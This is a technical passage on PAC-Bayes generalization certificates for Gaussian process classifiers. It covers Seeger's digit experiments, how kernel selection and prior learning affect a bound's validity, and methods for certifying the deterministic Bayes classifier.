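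Seeger advises against using the bound for model selection by computing it for several kernels and keeping the one with the lowest value. The theorem guarantees only that the bound exceeds the true risk on nearly all samples. The two need not rise and fall together, so the kernel with the lowest bound need not have the lowest risk. In his view, bounds on samples of moderate size are better seen as "secondary 'safety nets'" alongside a more accurate criterion, such as cross-validation or the marginal likelihood.

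He nevertheless ran the test, using the sparse method with C = 120 and n = 5,000. On each of six samples, he computed the bound and the test risk for 54 values of w from 2.4 to 13. (A larger w means a shorter length scale.) The two curves had very similar shapes, and choosing the w with the lowest bound would have worked well.

This success depended on the KL term. The training risk alone predicted the test risk poorly, and minimising it would usually have led to a length scale that was too short. But Seeger was cautious, because the gap between the bound and the test risk was about ten times as large as the variation in either curve. A small change in how the gap depends on w could have moved the bound's minimum.

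Seeger's thesis adds a second task, eights against nines, on the full 28-by-28-pixel images. With n = 8,000 and k = 800, the training risk was 1.05%, the test risk 2.20% and the bound 5.68%. This guarantee is similar to the earlier ones, but the bound was less reliable for choosing the kernel. When w became too small, the test risk rose sharply and the bound did not rise enough to match. With w fixed at 1.5, the bound also did not track the test risk as C varied. In both cases it was biased towards functions that were too smooth, which suggests that it gives the KL divergence too much weight relative to the training risk. Seeger concluded that model selection with the PAC bounds of the time was "risky at best".

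The bound held in all of these failures, so a valid certificate can still be a poor guide to choosing a kernel. Two digit-classification tasks are too few to estimate how often the bound would lead to a poor choice.

### Later experiments

The closest later replication is a course project, Zhang's *Gaussian Processes Classification and its PAC-Bayes Generalization Error Bounds* (2013). Zhang trained the same kind of sparse classifier on 3,000 twos and threes with 300 active examples, but used different preprocessing and a different noise model from Seeger's. Zhang tried 64 kernels, varying both C and w over seven orders of magnitude.

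The lowest bound was 9.2%, for a classifier with a training risk of 1.4% and a test risk of 2.8%. This result falls between Seeger's for 2,000 and 5,000 examples, and the ratio of bound to test risk, 3.3, is similar to his. Zhang doesn't state δ for this experiment, but its value has little effect, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 would add only about 0.14 percentage points to the bound at this sample size. Dividing δ equally among the 64 kernels, to allow for selecting the lowest bound, would add another 0.15 points.

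Choosing a kernel by its bound worked better in Zhang's experiments than in Seeger's second task. The kernel with the lowest bound had a test risk of 2.76%, and the lowest test risk among the 64 kernels was 2.71%. But most of the 64 were plainly unsuitable, and rejecting those is easier than choosing between good ones.

The bounds were much weaker on six small public data sets. Zhang used 100 training examples at a time and δ = 0.5, which allows the bound to fail on half of all samples, yet some bounds still exceeded 50%. With so few examples, the bound is high on noisy data even if the KL divergence is zero. For example, a training risk of 25% then gives a bound of about 40%.

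Other researchers have used GP classifiers to compute bounds for neural networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) relies on many randomly initialised networks behaving approximately like draws from a GP. The bound depends on the prior probability of the training labels, which the paper estimates with the matching GP and expectation propagation. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) follows the same approach.

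Seeger approximates the exact posterior but computes the risk and KL divergence of the approximate posterior exactly, so the theorem applies in full. The neural-network calculations instead approximate a term of the bound itself. If expectation propagation overestimates the probability of the labels, the complexity term is too small and the reported number may be lower than the theorem allows. Such estimates can help to explain why networks generalise, but an assessor could not accept one as a certificate without a limit on the approximation error.

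## Choosing the kernel and training for a lower bound

A certificate is valid only if the kernel doesn't depend on the n examples used to compute it. Standard GP practice breaks this condition because the usual software adjusts C and ℓ to maximise the marginal likelihood of the training labels. If the developer then puts the tuned kernel into the KL formula and treats the prior as fixed, the theorem doesn't guarantee the result. This is the most common error with these bounds, and it is hard to notice because the calculation runs without errors and gives a plausible number.

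### How wrong the number can be

The damage depends on how flexible the kernel is. An extreme case is K(x, x′) = g(x) g(x′), where g is a neural network that outputs +1 or −1. Every function drawn from this prior has the form a·g(x), where a has a standard normal distribution. Suppose the clinic's 5,000 labels were coin tosses and the developer trained g until it reproduced all of them. A posterior on a with mean 3 and variance 0.25 then has almost no training error and a KL divergence of only 4.8 nats. The formula gives a bound of 0.29%, but the true error is 50%, because the KL divergence measures only the change in a and all the learning took place in g.

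Deep kernel learning is a realistic version of this example. A neural network turns each input into a list of features, and an RBF kernel compares the features. Achituve, Shamsian and colleagues warn in *Personalized Federated Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2021) that such models can overfit even more than ordinary neural networks.

An RBF kernel with two parameters can't memorise labels in this way, and correcting the error raises the bound only slightly. But a developer can also leak information from S in less obvious ways, such as by choosing the type of kernel after plotting the data. Standardising the inputs with means and standard deviations computed from S also leaks information, because the length scale is then measured in units that depend on the sample.

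### Fixing the kernel without the sample

The simplest valid option is to choose the kernel from knowledge of the task before looking at the training sample S. This adds no extra term to the bound, but a poorly chosen kernel can make the KL divergence or the training error large.

Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues (2025) show in *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* that, for a broad class of PAC-Bayes bounds including Maurer's, the lowest value any posterior can reach depends only on the distribution of training error among functions drawn from the prior. A prior with a higher average error can therefore give a lower bound. In their example, with 500 examples and δ = 0.05, one prior gives equal weight to a perfect classifier and to one that is wrong half the time. Its average error is 25%, and the best bound they report is 6.2%. Another prior puts all its weight on a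 classifier with a 10% error, and its bound is 15.5%.

Functions drawn from a zero-mean GP prior have an average accuracy of 50% whatever the kernel, so the average can't be used to compare kernels. A good kernel gives more probability to the rare accurate functions than a bad one does.

A developer without a good guess can choose the kernel on a separate selection sample, as Seeger did. The developer can then tune any number of kernel parameters by any criterion, including the marginal likelihood, but the examples used don't count towards n. If the clinic set aside 1,000 of its 5,000 scans, and the empirical risk and KL divergence stayed at 1% and 100 nats, its bound would rise from 4.7% to 5.3%. The selection sample doesn't have to come from the same distribution as S, so the clinic could instead use old scans from another hospital, though the bound might then be higher.

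### Paying for a grid of kernels

The developer can also choose the kernel on S itself, with the same remedy as for Catoni's β: fix a finite list of candidates in advance and divide δ among them. If each candidate θ gets a share δp_θ, with the weights p_θ adding up to 1, the union bound ensures that all the candidates' bounds hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. The smaller share adds ln(1/p_θ) to the budget:

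kl(R_S(Q) || R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P_θ) + ln(1/p_θ) + ln(2√n/δ)] / n.

Reeb and colleagues also derive this by treating the whole list as one prior, the mixture of all the P_θ with weights p_θ. The mixture's density is at least p_θ times the density of P_θ, so Q's KL divergence from the mixture exceeds KL(Q||P_θ) by at most ln(1/p_θ). The exact divergence from the mixture would give a tighter bound but is generally too hard to compute.

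Their grid covers the logarithm of each kernel parameter, C and ℓ², from −6 to 6 in steps of 0.01, which makes 1,201 values. The length scale ℓ therefore runs from 0.05 to 20 in steps of half a per cent. With equal weights on the grid values, each parameter adds ln(1,201), or 7.09 nats, to the bound's complexity term, so two parameters add 14.2 nats. A kernel with a separate length scale for each of 26 inputs has 27 parameters and adds 191 nats, which is 0.016 per example when n = 12,000.

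The table compares these costs for the clinic, assuming throughout that the empirical risk is 1% and the KL divergence is 100 nats.

| How the clinic chooses the kernel | Cost | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | None | 4.7% |
| Grid, 2 parameters | 14.2 nats | 5.0% |
| Separate selection sample | 1,000 scans | 5.3% |
| Grid, 27 parameters | 191 nats | 8.9% |
| Grid, 65 parameters | 461 nats | 14.1% |

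With two parameters, the grid raises the clinic's bound as much as giving up about 575 scans would, so it is a better choice than a large selection sample. With 27 parameters, the increase is equivalent to losing about 3,200 scans, and a selection sample is likely to be better. The extra length scales might reduce the KL divergence or the training error enough to offset part of that increase.

The inequality holds for every kernel on the grid at once, so the developer can use any criterion to choose among them. The developer can therefore avoid the common error by tuning the kernel on S by marginal likelihood as usual, rounding its parameters to the grid, retraining with the rounded kernel and adding 14.2 nats. The developer must still fix the grid before seeing S. A published grid is convenient because an assessor can check that it is older than the data.

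The weights can be unequal. If the developer gives half the total weight to one favourite kernel and divides the rest equally among the other 1.4 million combinations, the penalty is 0.7 nats for the favourite and 14.9 nats for any other kernel.

Without a grid, a kernel chosen from a continuous range has weight zero and an infinite penalty. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) makes the same point about λ, a constant in another form of the bound. Remedies for picking λ from a continuum after seeing the data include a union bound, a discrete list and a hyper-prior, but not "silently taking a post-hoc infimum".

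A hyper-prior is a distribution over the kernel parameters. With a hyper-prior, the Gibbs classifier draws both its kernel parameters and its function at random, and the bound includes the KL divergence for both draws. If the hyper-prior is uniform on the logarithm of a parameter from −6 to 6, drawing that logarithm uniformly from an interval of width 0.01 adds ln(1,200), or 7.09 nats, to the KL divergence, which is practically the same as the grid adds.

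### Minimising the bound itself

Since the bound holds for every kernel on the grid and every posterior, a developer can train the model by searching for the lowest bound. Reeb and colleagues do this for GP regression in four steps:

1. Before looking at S, fix δ, the loss and the grid.
2. Treat the kernel parameters as continuous, and use gradient descent to lower the bound over the kernel parameters, the noise level and the positions of the inducing points.
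3. Round the logarithm of each kernel parameter to the nearest value on the grid.
4. Recompute the posterior, the training risk and the KL divergence with the rounded kernel, add the cost of the grid, and invert the binary kl.

Only the kernel parameters need rounding. The noise level here affects only the posterior Q, so the developer can tune it on S without any penalty, as with the inducing points.

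Earlier methods minimised looser bounds, such as the square-root form, apparently because the inverse of the binary kl seemed hard to differentiate. But its derivatives have simple formulas. Write q for the empirical risk, p for the bound and B for the budget per example. Then

∂p/∂B = p(1 − p)/(p − q)

∂p/∂q = [p(1 − p)/(p − q)] × ln[p(1 − q)/(q(1 − p))].

Correcting one more training example lowers the bound only if it increases the KL divergence by less than the logarithm in the second formula. For the clinic, this limit is about 1.6 nats.

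To apply the theorem to regression, Reeb and colleagues count a prediction as wrong when it misses the true value by more than a tolerance, usually 0.6 standard deviations of the output. They compared their method with a full GP trained by marginal likelihood and two standard sparse methods, VFE and FITC. For a fair comparison, they rounded every method's kernel to the same grid and applied the same penalty, with δ = 0.01. The table gives averages over ten repetitions, with 500 inducing points for the sparse methods.

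| Data set | Training method | Bound | Test Gibbs risk | Test mean squared error | KL/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| boston (full GP) | Bound | 33.3% | 11.5% | 0.167 | 0.104 |
| boston (full GP) | Marginal likelihood | 43.2% | 9.6% | 0.114 | 0.405 |
| pol (sparse GP) | Bound | 8.3% | 1.5% | 0.036 | 0.035 |
| pol (sparse GP) | VFE | 19.8% | 0.6% | 0.015 | 0.190 |
| pol (sparse GP) | FITC | 24.7% | 3.2% | 0.027 | 0.168 |
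| kin40k (sparse GP) | Bound | 11.5% | 3.4% | 0.049 | 0.050 |
| kin40k (sparse GP) | VFE | 21.2% | 1.1% | 0.024 | 0.202 |
| kin40k (sparse GP) | FITC | 27.7% | 4.8% | 0.053 | 0.179 |

Across the numbers of inducing points, the new method's bounds were lower than those of the standard sparse methods by a factor of 1.3 to 2 on kin40k, roughly 2 on pol and more than 3 on a fourth data set, sarcos. Its test error was usually somewhat higher. On both sparse data sets in the table, VFE made fewer errors than the new method, although FITC made more.

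Reeb and colleagues attribute the higher test error to underfitting. Their method keeps the posterior close to the prior, and on the sparse data sets it learned a noise variance 4 to 28 times as large as VFE's. On the boston data, the full GP trained by marginal likelihood had a training risk of 2.5% and a test risk of 9.6%, a clear sign of overfitting. With the bound as the objective, the two risks were 9.3% and 11.5%. Seeger saw the same tendency when he chose kernels by their bounds. In his second task, this favoured functions that were too smooth.

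A developer therefore has to decide whether the certificate or the accuracy matters more. If an assessor requires a certified limit of 10% on pol, only the model trained on the bound passes, even though the VFE model makes less than half as many test errors.

On pol, which has 26 inputs and 12,000 training examples, the grid adds 0.016 per example to the bound's complexity term, almost a third of the total. Without it, the bound would be about 6.5% instead of 8.3%. A coarser grid would lower the bound a little. In a test on artificial data with three inputs, Reeb and colleagues found that steps of 0.1 in the logarithm left the training risk and KL divergence practically unchanged, while steps of 1 were too coarse. If this finding carries over to pol, steps of 0.1 would reduce the grid's contribution by 62 nats in total and lower the bound to about 7.7%.

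A conference reviewer of Reeb and colleagues' paper doubted that the method would scale, because the number of parameter combinations grows so quickly with the number of inputs. The computation avoids this problem because gradient descent doesn't have to visit every combination and the penalty grows only in proportion to the number of parameters. It is still unclear whether a coarse grid is accurate enough with dozens of length scales. Another reviewer noted that the method builds its posterior from a Gaussian noise model but evaluates it by whether each prediction falls within the tolerance. The reviewer suggested that uniform noise would match this criterion better and might also reduce the loss of accuracy.

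Reeb and colleagues left classification for future work. The main components are available, since the empirical Gibbs risk is a smooth function of the posterior means and variances, and the KL formula is the same. However, their regression results don't show how much lower a classifier's bound would be. A developer would also need to write or adapt the software, because their published code is a research prototype that they don't maintain.

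### Learning the prior from part of the sample

The sample used to choose the kernel can also be used to build the prior. *Deep Actor-Critics with Tight Risk Certificates* (2025) describes the general method of splitting the data into a set S₀ for building the prior and a set S₁ for computing the bound. For a GP classifier, the developer can train on S₀ and use the resulting posterior as the prior P. This prior already makes good predictions, so the final posterior needs to differ less from it. The developer can train the final posterior on all the data, but the bound must use the empirical risk on S₁ alone, with n equal to the size of S₁.

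If the clinic splits its scans in half, n falls to 2,500. With an empirical risk of 1%, the bound then improves only if the KL divergence falls from 100 nats to below 46. Whether the divergence falls that far depends on how much the model learned from the first half of the scans.

The method was in use before it was applied to neural networks. According to *Efficient hyperparameter optimization by way of PAC-Bayes bound minimization* (2020), a 2007 paper built a prior for a kernel SVM from held-out training data and used a grid search to choose the kernel parameters with the lowest bound. Test error was similar to that from tenfold cross-validation.

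A large model may need an informed prior to get a useful bound. *Information on trajectories* (2026) computes bounds for the last layer of a deep network using the same data and two priors. A prior centred at zero gave a bound on the risk of 41.7, which is vacuous, while a prior centred on trained weights gave 0.153, against a risk of 0.078 on held-out data. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026), which deals with models of control systems, also finds that the certificate is lost with an uninformative prior. The standard theorem allows a prior centred on trained weights only if the training didn't use the examples that enter the bound.

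Picard-Weibel and colleagues doubt that such results explain much about learning. To get a low bound, developers often give the prior a very small variance, which keeps the posterior very close to the prior. Nearly all the learning then takes place on S₀, and the guarantee is usually close to what S₁ would give if it were used as an ordinary test set.

Another weakness of splitting is that the final bound ignores how much data went into the prior. As *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) explains, the denominator counts only the examples used for the last step, so a prior built from 4,000 scans gets no more credit than one built from 40 with the same predictions. *Recursive PAC-Bayes* (2024) recovers this information. Let Q₁ be the distribution learned from S₀ and Q₂ the final posterior. For a constant γ between 0 and 1,

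R(Q₂) = [R(Q₂) − γR(Q₁)] + γR(Q₁).

The developer bounds the two parts separately. The bound on R(Q₁) can use the whole sample because the original prior for Q₁ didn't depend on any of the data. The bound on the excess risk, the part in square brackets, uses Q₁ as its prior and therefore needs data that wasn't used to train Q₁. If R(Q₁) is at most 6%, γ is ½ and the excess risk is at most 1%, then R(Q₂) is at most ½ × 6% + 1% = 4%.

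This works best when Q₁ and Q₂ make many of the same errors, because the difference between their losses then varies little from one example to the next. The PAC-Bayes-kl theorem doesn't take advantage of low variance, so the method needs a different bound for the excess risk. The method was not designed specifically for GPs, but nothing in the decomposition excludes them.

The prior can also depend on the unknown data distribution, because that distribution does not change with the sample. Nobody can compute a "localised" prior of this kind exactly, but the second posterior in Flynn's regression bounds approximates one.

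### Transferring a kernel from other tasks

If related tasks are available, the developer can learn the kernel from them and keep the whole sample for the bound. Achituve and colleagues tried this with GP classifiers in federated learning, where many clients, such as phones or hospitals, train a shared model without pooling their data. The clients share a neural network that computes the features for an RBF kernel, and each client trains its own GP classifier on those features.

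To test the bound, they divided CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs in ten classes, among 100 clients. In their CIFAR-10 experiments a client generally had only two of the classes, so its task was binary. They trained the shared network on 90 clients, froze it, and computed bounds with δ = 0.01 for the other ten, using four amounts of training data for each. Every estimated bound was above the client's test error, and none was vacuous. The paper shows the values only in a plot but reports a strong correlation between the bounds and the actual errors.

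The experiment gave similar results with two larger networks, one with about 11.4 million parameters. Choosing those parameters from a grid of 1,201 values each would add a penalty of about 81 million nats. Here they add no penalty, because none of the new client's data influenced them. The theorem applies even if the new client doesn't resemble the old ones, although a poor match would raise the new client's bound.

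These bounds are estimates, however, because the posterior isn't Gaussian. Achituve and colleagues use a technique called Pólya-Gamma augmentation, which adds a random variable for each training example. Given all these variables, written together as ω, the posterior on the training values is Gaussian. Averaged over ω, it is a mixture of Gaussians, and its KL divergence has no closed form. They show that

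KL(Q||P) = E_ω[KL(Q(f_S | ω) || P(f_S))] − I(f_S; ω),

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much f_S and ω reveal about each other. The divergence inside the average has the usual Gaussian formula, so random draws of ω are enough to estimate the first term. The mutual information is harder because it involves the overall density of ω, which they estimate by averaging over other random draws of f_S.

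That estimate is biased in the unsafe direction. It takes the logarithm of an average over a limited number of draws, which by Jensen's inequality is too low on average, so the estimated KL divergence and the bound also tend to be too low. Leaving out the mutual information would be safer. Since it is never negative, the first term alone is an upper limit on the KL divergence. An assessor would still need a limit on the sampling error in that term and in the empirical risk. A Gaussian posterior from the Laplace approximation, with the same frozen network, would avoid the problem.

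Other methods give a guarantee for tasks that haven't arrived yet. Alquier describes the usual setting, in which tasks are i.i.d. draws from a distribution over tasks. *PACOH* (2020) proves a bound for this setting with one term for the limited number of examples in each task and another for the limited number of tasks. A bound computed on the new client's own sample doesn't need the second term or any assumption about how tasks arise.

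The 90 original clients can't use the standard theorem in the same way, because their data helped to shape the kernel. Boroujeni, Krause and Ferrari-Trecate (2024), in *Personalized Federated Learning of Probabilistic Models*, deal with this by means of differential privacy. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one training example never changes the probability of any outcome by more than a factor of e^ε. A prior chosen by such an algorithm can depend only slightly on any one example, and a modified PAC-Bayes bound allows for this with an extra term. For m examples, the term is

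½mε² + ε√(½m ln(4/δ)) + ln 2.

With 5,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the privacy penalty is 2.2 nats for ε = 0.01, 38 nats for ε = 0.1 and about 2,600 nats for ε = 1, so only strong privacy keeps the penalty small enough to be useful. Ordinary maximisation of the marginal likelihood is not differentially private at any ε, because it is deterministic and changing one example can change its result with certainty.

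## From the random classifier to the one that is deployed

The certificates computed so far apply to the Gibbs classifier, whose predictions are random, but products normally use the deterministic Bayes classifier. Leblanc and Germain give breast cancer diagnosis as an example where random predictions would be unacceptable, because a patient must receive one consistent diagnosis. A posterior concentrated on one function has an infinite KL divergence from a GP prior, so the PAC-Bayes theorem can't cover the Bayes classifier directly, and certifying it takes a further step.

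### The factor of two

Write g(x, t) for the Gibbs error at an example, Φ(−t μ(x)/σ(x)). If the Bayes classifier errs there, the mean μ(x) is on the wrong side of zero, so g is at least ½. The Bayes classifier's own error at an example is either 0 or 1, and in both cases it is at most 2g. Averaging over the data distribution gives

R(Bayes) ≤ 2 R(Q).

Langford and Shawe-Taylor call this a folk theorem in *PAC-Bayes & Margins*. Its usual form concerns a majority vote over the functions in Q. Wherever the majority is wrong, at least half of the functions are wrong.

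The majority vote and the sign of the mean can differ. If the latent value at some input is −1 with probability 60% and +4 with probability 40%, the majority vote is −1 but the mean is +1. They always agree under a Gaussian posterior because it is symmetric about its mean. The draws μ + u and μ − u are equally likely, and if μ is positive, at least one of them is positive, and both are when |u| < μ. Most draws are therefore positive whenever the mean is positive. The exact Bayesian posterior can be skewed, so Seeger counts this agreement as one way a Gaussian approximation makes the analysis easier.

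Without further information, the factor of two can't be improved. Suppose that slightly more than half of the functions in Q are wrong at 13.4% of inputs, and all of them are right everywhere else. The Gibbs risk is then about 6.7%, while the Bayes classifier errs on 13.4% of inputs. At the other extreme, the Gibbs classifier could err 40% of the time at every input while the Bayes classifier never errs. Seeger hoped for a theorem that would bring the factor close to 1 for particular families of P and Q, but left it as an open problem.

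### Confident mistakes

The same argument gives a better factor for mistakes that are not close calls. Seeger considers examples where the mean is at least γ posterior standard deviations on the wrong side of zero. The Gibbs error there is at least Φ(γ), so by Markov's inequality the probability of such an example is at most

R(Q)/Φ(γ).

At γ = 0 this is the factor of two again. For the clinic, whose Gibbs bound is 4.7%, the limit falls from 9.4% at γ = 0 to 5.6% at γ = 1 and 4.8% at γ = 2. It never falls below the Gibbs bound, because Φ(γ) is always less than 1.

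This is useful if the clinic can refer uncertain cases to a specialist. If a radiologist reviews every scan whose mean is within one standard deviation of zero, at most 5.6% of all scans receive a wrong label without review. The clinic can choose γ after seeing the data, because the inequality holds for every γ once R(Q) is within its limit. But the 5.6% is a share of all scans, so if the radiologist reviews half of them, the error rate among the rest could be as high as 11%.

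### The cost in Seeger's experiments

Seeger measured the test error of the Bayes classifier alongside that of the Gibbs classifier. The last column doubles the Gibbs bound.

| Method | n | Gibbs test risk | Bayes test error | Gibbs bound | Bayes bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 500 | 4.69% | 3.39% | 18.2% | 36.4% |
| Laplace | 5,000 | 1.95% | 1.71% | 7.6% | 15.2% |
| Laplace | 9,000 | 1.72% | 1.58% | 7.1% | 14.1% |
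| Sparse | 5,000 | 2.07% | 0.84% | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Sparse | 9,000 | 1.16% | 0.42% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

In every row, the more accurate classifier has the worse guarantee. For the sparse method at n = 5,000, the Gibbs bound is about 3 times the test risk, and the Bayes bound is 16 times the test error.

The two classifiers differ much more for the sparse method than for Laplace. Seeger tentatively attributes this to the prior variance C, which was 120 in nine of the ten sparse repetitions at n = 5,000 and most often 5 for Laplace. A large C tends to increase the posterior variance, which makes the Gibbs classifier draw the wrong sign more often, even where the mean has the right sign.

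The test figures are consistent with this. The Bayes classifier misclassifies 0.84% of the digits. Even if the Gibbs classifier always misclassified those too, they would account for only 0.84 percentage points of its 2.07% error rate, so at least 59% of its errors fall on digits that the Bayes classifier gets right. The factor of two does not reflect this because it covers the worst case, in which all the Gibbs errors come from inputs where the vote is nearly tied.

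### Deploying the Gibbs classifier as it is

The simplest way to avoid the doubling is to deploy the Gibbs classifier. Seeger's bounds apply to it unchanged, but in his sparse experiment at n = 5,000 it made about two and a half times as many errors as the Bayes classifier.

The random classifier is also slower, because each prediction needs the posterior variance. With the Laplace approximation and 5,000 training examples, this takes on the order of 25 million operations instead of 5,000. Seeger describes a shortcut that quickly computes lower and upper limits on the variance, draws from the wider Gaussian and accepts or rejects the draw by a random test. The system computes the exact variance only when the test fails, which happens in about one prediction in ten if both limits are within 10% of the true variance. The accepted draws still have exactly the right distribution, so the certificate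 remains valid.

A developer can seed the random number generator with the input so that the same input always gets the same label. Two slightly different scans of one patient could still receive different labels.

### Keeping a single drawn function

Another option is to draw one function from Q and use it for every prediction. Leblanc and Germain call the bounds for this case "disintegrated". One version follows from the proof of the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem. Write r(f) for the density of Q relative to P at f. Since averaging over Q is the same as averaging over P with weights r(f),

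E_Q[exp(n D(f))/r(f)] ≤ E_P[exp(n D(f))].

The average of the right side over samples is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality to the sample and the draw together shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over both,

kl(R_S(f) || R(f)) ≤ [ln r(f) + ln(2√n/δ)]/n,

where R_S(f) and R(f) are the training and true error of the function drawn.

The bound for a single function f drawn from Q replaces the KL divergence, which is the average of ln r(f) over Q, with the value of ln r(f) for that function. This value is easy to compute for a GP because r(f) is the ratio Q(f_S)/P(f_S) at the training inputs. In the earlier example with one training input and a KL divergence of 0.60 nats, ln r(f) is 1.30 nats for a draw one standard deviation above the mean and −0.11 nats for a draw one standard deviation below it.

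The bound loosens if the developer draws several functions and keeps the best one. Choosing the best of ten, for example, adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, to the bound's complexity term. A single draw doesn't recover the accuracy of the Bayes classifier either, because its expected error is the Gibbs risk.

The method could be applied to GP classifiers, but a drawn function has a value at every possible input, so the system can't store it in full. It would have to store the values at the inputs it has already classified and draw each new value conditionally on them, which becomes slower as predictions accumulate.

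### Bounds from pairs of draws

Second-order bounds use the chance that two functions drawn independently from Q are both wrong. At a given example this chance is g². Where the Bayes classifier errs, g² is at least ¼, so

R(Bayes) ≤ 4 E[g²].

If g is 0.1 at every example, doubling gives a limit of 20%, while the second-order limit is only 4% because two independent draws rarely make the same mistake. When the errors come from near ties, g² is close to ¼ and the second-order bound has no advantage.

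For a GP classifier, the average of g² on the training sample is as easy to compute as the Gibbs risk. But bounding its true value requires applying the PAC-Bayes theorem to pairs of functions, which doubles the KL divergence. For Seeger's sparse classifier at n = 5,000, the divergence rises from about 139 to 278 nats. Even if two draws never erred together on any training example, the final bound would be 22%, well above the 13.4% from doubling the Gibbs bound.

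Leblanc and Germain also describe a "binomial" bound, which uses the chance that at least half of N draws are wrong, and the C-bound, which uses both the mean and the variance of g. With N = 3, the KL divergence triples, and the binomial bound for Seeger's classifier can't be lower than 16%.

Leblanc and Germain compared these methods on majority votes of simple decision rules and of decision trees, not on GPs. The second-order bound was higher than the doubled bound on all twelve data sets, and the C-bound was higher on all seven where they tried it. But training to minimise the second-order bound often gave a more accurate classifier.

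### The 2025 framework for a fixed classifier

Leblanc and Germain's own method starts from an exact identity. For any classifier h, let a be the average Gibbs error on the examples that h gets right, and b the average Gibbs error on those it gets wrong. The Gibbs risk is then a(1 − R(h)) + bR(h), and solving for R(h) gives

R(h) = (R(Q) − a)/(b − a), provided that a and b differ.

For the Bayes classifier, a is at least 0 and b is at least ½. Substituting these bounds gives the factor of two, and any tighter lower bound on a or b reduces that factor.

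For a majority vote over a finite list of classifiers, the lower limit on b can be above 0.5. With three voters of weight 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the smallest possible majority has a weight of 0.6. If Q picks one voter at random according to these weights, b is therefore at least 0.6, and the factor falls from 2 to 1.67. Finding the smallest majority means finding the most even split of the weights, which is hard in general for a long list, but existing algorithms do it quickly enough for this purpose.

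On ADULT, one of the twelve data sets, this gave a bound of 23.2%, while doubling gave 46.9%, and the test error was almost the same. On the ten-class version of MNIST, the bound fell only from 26.9% to 23.6%, and the test error rose from 8.0% to 22.6%. The method adjusts the weights to make ties less likely, which can make the vote less accurate.

The framework can be applied to a GP classifier, but it gains little. With a continuous kernel, the posterior mean passes smoothly through zero at the boundary between the classes, so a mistake near the boundary can have a Gibbs error only just above ½. The best limit on b that holds at every input is therefore ½, and the factor stays at two. Leblanc and Germain also show how to estimate a and b from the training sample, but h must then be fixed before the sample is drawn.

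### Margins

Langford and Shawe-Taylor work in the opposite direction, starting with a deterministic linear classifier and constructing a Gibbs classifier around it. Their prior on the weights is a standard Gaussian. The posterior matches the prior in every direction perpendicular to the classifier's weight vector w, and along w it is the prior restricted to values beyond a threshold. By symmetry, the majority vote over this posterior is the original classifier.

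The threshold depends on γ, the smallest distance from any training example to the boundary when w and the inputs are scaled to length at most 1. A threshold of 3/γ keeps the Gibbs classifier's training error below 0.14%. The KL divergence is minus the logarithm of the prior probability of exceeding the threshold. For γ = 0.25, the KL divergence is 75 nats, however many weights the classifier has.

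Doubling the resulting Gibbs bound gives one certificate for the original classifier. A second theorem avoids doubling the bound by using a posterior so concentrated that randomisation rarely changes a margin by more than γ/2. This approach doubles the threshold and raises the KL divergence to about 292 nats. The table compares the two certificates for γ = 0.25, n = 5,000 and δ = 0.01.

| Training examples with a margin below γ | Doubled Gibbs bound | Direct margin bound |
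|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 33% | 24% |

The direct bound is better when the training error is substantial, because it doesn't double that error.

These results are for linear classifiers, but they could be extended to GPs because the posterior mean is a linear function of the kernel's features and the bounds don't depend on the number of features. The difficulty is getting a large enough margin. The minimum margin of 0.024 in Seeger's SVM experiment corresponds to a KL divergence of about 7,700 nats. A developer would have to choose a larger margin γ and count some training examples as margin errors.

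Langford and Shawe-Taylor's approach also suggests an easy way to tighten the doubled bound for GPs, which is to multiply the posterior mean by a positive constant. This doesn't change the Bayes classifier, but it changes the Gibbs classifier and the KL divergence. In the earlier Laplace example with one training input, doubling the mean from 0.40 to 0.80 raises the KL divergence from 0.09 to 0.33 nats and lowers the Gibbs error on that example from 33% to 19%. The constant affects only Q, so the developer can try many values, keep the lowest bound and double it.

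### Bounds that skip the Gibbs classifier

Compression bounds apply directly to a deterministic classifier, but Seeger's gave the sparse Bayes classifier an error bound of 30.5%. Pick-to-Learn, a newer compression-based method, has produced much tighter bounds for neural networks. In *Pick-to-Learn and Self-Certified Gaussian Process Approximations*, Marks and Paccagnan (2025) show that the method covers GPs trained on a greedily chosen subset of the data. They report bounds that compare favourably with both PAC-Bayes and held-out testing on several real data sets. Their result concerns GPs in general, and Seeger's sparse classifier, which also selects its active examples greedily, would be a natural case to try.

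### Disagreement with a certified classifier

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound the error of any model through a second model, the surrogate, that already has a good certificate. The target model can be wrong only where the surrogate is wrong or the two disagree, so

R(target) ≤ R(surrogate) + probability of disagreement.

Estimating the disagreement requires new inputs from the same distribution, but no labels. The surrogate can be a Gibbs classifier, in which case the disagreement is an average over its random draws.

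Bazinet and colleagues ran their experiments on neural networks. On ten-class MNIST, a randomised surrogate network with a PAC-Bayes bound of 2.3% gave the target network a bound of 4.8%, against a test error of 0.5%. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate bound of 14.0% gave a target bound of 28.1%, against a test error of 5.8%. The lowest target bounds, 1.8% and 17.4%, came from surrogates trained on a random subset of the data, because the rest could serve as their test set. Bazinet and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable surrogate may be hard to find for a very complex model.

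A GP classifier has an obvious surrogate, since the Gibbs classifier uses the same posterior as the Bayes classifier. The chance that they disagree at an input x also has a simple formula,

Φ(−|μ(x)|/σ(x)),

so no random draws are necessary.

Seeger's test figures show roughly what this could achieve for the sparse method at n = 5,000. When the Bayes classifier errs on a digit, the Gibbs classifier errs with probability between one half and one, so the two must disagree on between 1.2% and 2.1% of the test digits. If 5,000 new unlabelled digits gave the same rates, the upper limit on the disagreement at δ = 0.01 would be between 1.8% and 2.7%. Adding the Gibbs bound of 6.7% gives the Bayes classifier a certificate of 8.5% to 9.4%, instead of 13.4%, with a total failure probability of at most 2%.

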